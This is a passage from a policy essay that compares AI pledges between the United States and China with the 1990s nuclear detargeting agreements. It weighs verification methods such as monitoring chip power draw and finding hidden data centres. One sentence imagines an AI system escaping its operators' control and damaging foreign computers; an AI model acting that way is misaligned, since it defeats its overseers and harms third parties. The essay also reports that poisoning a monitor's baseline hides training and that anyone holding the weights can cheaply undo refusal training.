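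Detargeting also fits Osgood's GRIT scheme, but only as an opening move. Yeltsin's 1992 plan called for detargeting first and then the removal of warheads, but the two governments took only the first, easier step. GRIT depends on a sequence of gestures, and a single small one may not persuade anyone. *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022) reports a survey experiment in which American respondents readily took a small troop mobilisation as proof of hostility but doubted conciliatory gestures.

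*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 study by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner for CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, applied the theory to AI. It added two kinds of cost from later scholarship to Fearon's two. A government bears installment costs later whatever it does, while it bears reducible costs now and can recover them through its later behaviour. The study's examples include public promises to test AI models (tied hands), expensive testing facilities (sunk costs), continuing checks on the chips in data centres (installment costs) and investment in models whose workings people can interpret (reducible costs). A joint statement about human control, such as the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, falls under tied hands, but it constrains a government only weakly if nobody can tell when the government has broken it.

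### A worked example

Suppose a government thinks that a rival is equally likely to be restrained or hostile. Restrained states would make a certain pledge with probability 0.95 and hostile ones with probability 0.90, since it costs them little. The rival makes the pledge. By Bayes' rule, the probability that it is restrained is now

(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The government has learned almost nothing. Now suppose that inspectors visit, and that they would expose 60 per cent of the hostile states that pledged and never wrongly accuse a restrained one. The probability that a hostile state both pledges and passes inspection is then only 0.90 × 0.40 = 0.36. If the rival passes, the government's belief that it is restrained rises to about 73 per cent.

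The table adds a step that requires a sacrifice, such as moving weapons into storage, and shows what the government should conclude if the rival refuses to take it. All the probabilities are invented.

| What the rival does | Probability if restrained | Probability if hostile | Belief that it is restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the pledge | 0.95 | 0.90 | 51% |
| Makes the pledge and passes inspection | 0.95 | 0.36 | 73% |
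| Takes a costly step | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| Refuses to make the pledge | 0.05 | 0.10 | 33% |
| Refuses to take the costly step | 0.20 | 0.80 | 20% |

Refusing to make an easy pledge is more informative than making it. This gives governments a reason to sign, which is partly why their signatures mean so little. Repeating the pledge does not make it more informative if any state that made it once would readily make it again.

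The costly step most increases the government's belief that the other state is restrained, but a fifth of restrained states would refuse it, perhaps because they fear a third country. The government would then wrongly think them hostile. Inspection avoids this mistake as long as restrained states are willing to let inspectors in.

The effect of an inspection also depends on how much the government trusted its rival beforehand. If it had begun by thinking the rival only 10 per cent likely to be restrained, a clean inspection would raise that to about 23 per cent, and the government would still think the rival was probably not restrained.

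### Five possible AI pledges

The five AI pledges below range from one that major powers have already made to one that would require a new inspection system.

| Pledge | What changes | Time to reverse | What a rival can see | Accident it could prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Little today | Minutes if an automated system already exists, otherwise probably years | Almost nothing | A launch ordered by software alone |
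| No AI-enabled attacks on nuclear command systems | Orders to military hackers | Minutes | Some break-ins, but often not who did it or whether they used AI | A break-in that looks like the start of a nuclear attack |
| Incident notification | Staff and procedures | At once, by staying silent | Notices sent, but few of those withheld | Retaliation for an AI failure that looks like an attack |
| Pause in large training runs | The biggest development projects stop | Hours, though the lost time is gone | Little without inspectors | The creation of a dangerous model before safeguards are ready |
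| Inspected limits on computing | Chips go into monitored sites | Days to expel inspectors, then weeks or months to train a large model | A lot at declared sites, less elsewhere | The same accident, for as long as the limits hold |

The promise to keep nuclear use under human control is the closest to detargeting. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that leaders have little wish to hand nuclear decisions to a machine. In China, for example, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, can order a launch. If that is right, restrained and hostile leaders would be almost equally willing to make the promise, much as in the first row of the worked example.

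The Lima statement also covers only part of the danger. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the Washington research institute IAPS, explains that a person may formally authorise force after software has already shaped how that person sees the choice. The statement does not cover this influence. A government could say more by describing which steps in its warning system a person must carry out.

The promise may still be useful later. Keeping it now requires almost no sacrifice, but a future commander might want to automate a launch decision to save a few minutes. That commander would then have to argue against a settled policy, as would anyone who wanted to end the American practice of aiming missiles at the ocean.

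A pledge not to use AI to attack nuclear command systems would address a more plausible route to war than an unauthorized launch by a computer, because a country whose warning system fails during a crisis may suspect that an attack has begun. The victim might also discover a violation, whereas no country could detect a change in another's missile targets.

An intruder copying information from a nuclear command network can look the same as one preparing to disable it, and the victim may not know which country is responsible. Limiting a pledge to "AI-enabled" attacks makes this worse, because a government could admit the break-in but deny using AI. A pledge covering all attacks on nuclear command would be easier to judge.

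If an AI system escaped its operators' control during a test and damaged computers in another country, a quick message could persuade that country's government that nobody had ordered an attack. The message could also be a lie, since a government that had ordered an attack would have good reason to call it an accident. An incident notification channel would become more useful over time if officials sent notices about small failures that the other side could check for itself, as it can with notices of missile launches. The channel that the United States and China announced in September 2026 still has no published definition of an incident.

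### Checking a pause or a limit on computing

A leading country would give up far more by pausing large training runs than the United States gave up by detargeting. To verify a pause, a rival would have to determine whether the data centres it knows about are doing only what their owners say, and whether the other country has data centres, or large scattered collections of chips, that it has not declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate questions.

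Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent ways to check compliance. Security features inside the chips could record their activity. Devices outside the chips could intercept data passing between them, or measure physical signs such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and spying. These need the least preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. The researchers expect that cheats could get around the technical methods until these methods improve substantially.

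#### What the known chips are doing

A pause is hard to verify because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions with an old one. From outside, a data centre may look equally busy during a pause. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, therefore treat it as a separate task to confirm that known chips are not being used for a large training run.

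In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, published in November 2026, Tom Kimpson reported a small test of one verification method. He attached a sensor to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 chip and recorded its current for 23.4 hours. He fitted a statistical model to recordings of permitted work only, then used it to flag anything different. The model flagged at least 99.9 per cent of five-second samples containing training, including training disguised in five ways. When he hid 188 bursts of training among ordinary work, the monitor detected all of them, with a median delay of three seconds.

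This approach avoids a weakness in earlier detectors that learned from examples of cheating. Kimpson reports that Rahman and Tajdari's detector identified training with 98 per cent accuracy but caught only 43 per cent of one disguised kind that was not among its examples. This approach is also better than Vladimir Kozin's 1994 idea for an electronic tag on each missile, because the sensor measures electricity and does not rely on the chip's reports about itself.

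The monitor is reliable only if the first recording can be trusted. When Kimpson added 18 samples of training, about 90 seconds in all, to the 340 samples that set the alarm level, the monitor missed every sample of one kind of hidden training. It still caught undisguised training and raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so an inspector running an obvious test would have noticed nothing wrong. Someone would have to supervise the chips while making the recording.

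He also tested only one chip running a very small model, with an operator who did not adapt to the detector. The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,000 false alarms an hour, although a rate based on one alarm is very uncertain. Inspectors would need some way to combine the alarms before accusing anyone.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that would capture a data centre's network traffic so that both sides could later check it against the declared work. The design is still schematic, and it does not specify which work an agreement should allow.

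If inspectors cannot tell what the chips are doing, they can ask the owners to switch them off. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think a complete shutdown would remain a reliable last resort once all the chips were in monitored buildings. A shutdown would be much easier to confirm than a pause that left the chips free to do other work, but the owners would lose the income from that work.

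#### Chips that nobody has declared

Hidden data centres are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten measure their size in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that satellites can usually spot. A site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any air-conditioned building. They say nobody can confidently rule out a site of 10,000 or even 100,000 if its owner is trying to hide it.

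Part of the evidence comes from the research group Epoch AI, which had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to an owner but had identified the buildings housing just 15 per cent of them. The estimate of what satellites can detect comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

Whether a hidden site of this size matters depends on the limit. Four proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training runs above a set total number of operations, from 10²⁴ in the strictest to 10²⁷ in the loosest. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, around 40 per cent of an H100's peak, a hidden site with 10,000 chips would pass the strictest limit in about three days and the loosest in about eight years. A site with 100,000 chips could pass the loosest in under ten months.

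A loose limit is therefore much easier to enforce, but it may not stay useful, because better training methods let developers build equally dangerous models with less computing power. Governments would have to keep lowering the limit, and the sites they needed to find would become smaller.

Hidden sites also make a clean inspection weaker evidence. In the worked example, suppose half of the hostile states that inspectors would have exposed do their forbidden work at hidden sites instead. The inspectors then expose 30 per cent of hostile pledgers instead of 60, and a clean result raises belief that a pledger is not hostile to about 60 per cent instead of 73.

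Even so, an inspected limit on large training runs would take longer to break than a detargeting pledge, because such runs last weeks or months. If inspectors discovered a prohibited run after a few days, or if a government expelled them, that government's rivals would still have time to respond.

### Where the missile comparison fails

#### AI has no target setting

A strategic missile has one purpose, and a setting in its guidance computer determines where it will land. An AI model that helps biologists or programmers may also help people who design weapons or break into networks. No setting separates these uses cleanly, so a government cannot promise to stop "aiming" its AI at another country the way Clinton promised to stop aiming missiles.

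Patell and Guest discuss a measure similar to aiming missiles at the open ocean. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications, which describe how developers want their models to behave. A model might then refuse to help plan an attack that threatened another country's survival. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and anyone with access to a model's internal parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. A rival would also find it hard to check the model. The promise would share detargeting's main weaknesses and be less dependable than detargeting even when the government was sincere.

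#### The lead may change hands

Detargeting did not alter the balance between the American and Russian arsenals, and neither country could expect to make the other's weapons irrelevant with a few months of extra work. Some people expect AI to give one country that kind of advantage. Patell and Guest call this prospect speculative, but they think fear of it could tempt a rival into a preventive attack.

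Such a shift makes present restraint less informative. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, when it mostly cooperated with US-led institutions. American observers could not tell whether China was content with those institutions or was avoiding trouble until it became stronger. With AI, the United States may be in China's former position, since it leads and would be the one trying to reassure others.

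A hostile state that expected to become dominant would also give up a lot to prevent its rivals from acting early. If it would take the costly step in the worked example with probability 0.70 instead of 0.20, the step would raise belief to only about 53 per cent. Patell and Guest therefore doubt that sunk or installment costs can provide reassurance in the extreme case. CSET had suggested continuing checks on chips as an installment cost. These would still have some value, because what inspectors find matters as well as what the checks cost.

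Patell and Guest see more promise in escrow, in which a country would hand over valuable assets and lose them if it broke its word. Governments have little experience of this, and the assets might seem small compared with the gains from winning. Patell and Guest are less pessimistic about ordinary conditions. A rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, or expect to catch up in a few years, and so may need only modest reassurance.

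#### Presidents do not command the laboratories

Clinton and Yeltsin made promises about missiles "under their respective commands" and could keep those promises by giving an order. But private companies build the leading American AI systems, and Imbrie, Daniels and Toner point out that the companies' interests may differ from their government's. A president who promised a pause would probably need a law to enforce it.

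Foreign governments may not see much difference between a company and the state. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go. These military researchers treated the company's abilities as part of American power. A company could therefore alarm China with a system that the American government neither ordered nor controlled.

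The role of companies also helps in some ways. A law that binds them takes longer to repeal than a missile crew takes to change a setting, and foreigners can read it. Companies employ many people who might report a violation. They also buy most of their advanced chips through a supply chain with very few manufacturers, and inspectors can count those chips.

Investors may provide evidence too. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* argues that leaders can make their words credible when businesses facing strong competition make costly changes because they expect cooperation. If a president announced a long pause, a rival could take some comfort from seeing AI companies cancel their chip orders, while growing orders would suggest that the companies with the most money at stake did not believe the announcement.

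### The case for symbolic pledges and the case against

A promise that moves a rival's belief by only one percentage point could still be worth making if it gets officials talking. Patell and Guest classify private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but they value diplomacy for creating contacts that governments can use to negotiate and supervise stronger commitments. Diplomacy also lets a government find out whether the other side believes its assurances. The talks between the American and Russian defence ministries before the 1994 pledge had some of this value.

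A joint statement can also protect officials at home. An American who proposes sharing safety information with China may be accused of weakness, and the proposal is easier to make after both presidents have publicly said they want cooperation. This is plausible, but the 1998 pledge is a reason not to expect too much, since ten days after it the Pentagon's spokesman could not say what work would follow.

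But a symbolic pledge can also take the place of a more demanding one. The five nuclear powers' statement of 2000 may be an example, since it gave them something to offer the countries that wanted warheads taken off missiles. The five powers might have refused to remove the warheads anyway, in which case the statement displaced nothing.

How likely an AI pledge is to displace a stronger measure depends on whether one is ready. In 1994 one was ready, because crews could have put warheads into storage. Many of the technical methods for checking AI agreements still need to be built or tested against determined cheats. A vague promise about training could therefore displace the money and trials needed to create a working inspection system, rather than the system itself. Baker and colleagues call for research funding, pilot programmes with companies, and tests in which experts try to defeat the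 equipment. Governments can begin all of these before they agree on any limit.

Governments have less excuse for offering only a promise about human control of nuclear weapons. They could already explain to each other where people must check a computer's conclusions, and legislatures could write those checks into law. A government that keeps repeating the promise but declines to do either is using it much as the five nuclear powers used their statement in 2000.

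The public may also take more comfort from a pledge than is warranted. People can easily hear "Humans will control nuclear weapons" as "AI will not cause a nuclear war", although the pledge does not address mistaken warnings or attacks on command systems. The scepticism that Kim found in Americans would offer limited protection against this false comfort, because his survey covered gestures by foreign governments, whereas Clinton's audiences heard about detargeting from their own president.

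A government can reduce this risk by saying, when it announces a pledge, what its forces or companies will do differently, whether anyone can check, and how quickly it could reverse the pledge. These facts would barely reduce the pledge's value to a rival, whose experts would already know most of them, but they would make it harder for a politician to tell voters that the danger had gone.
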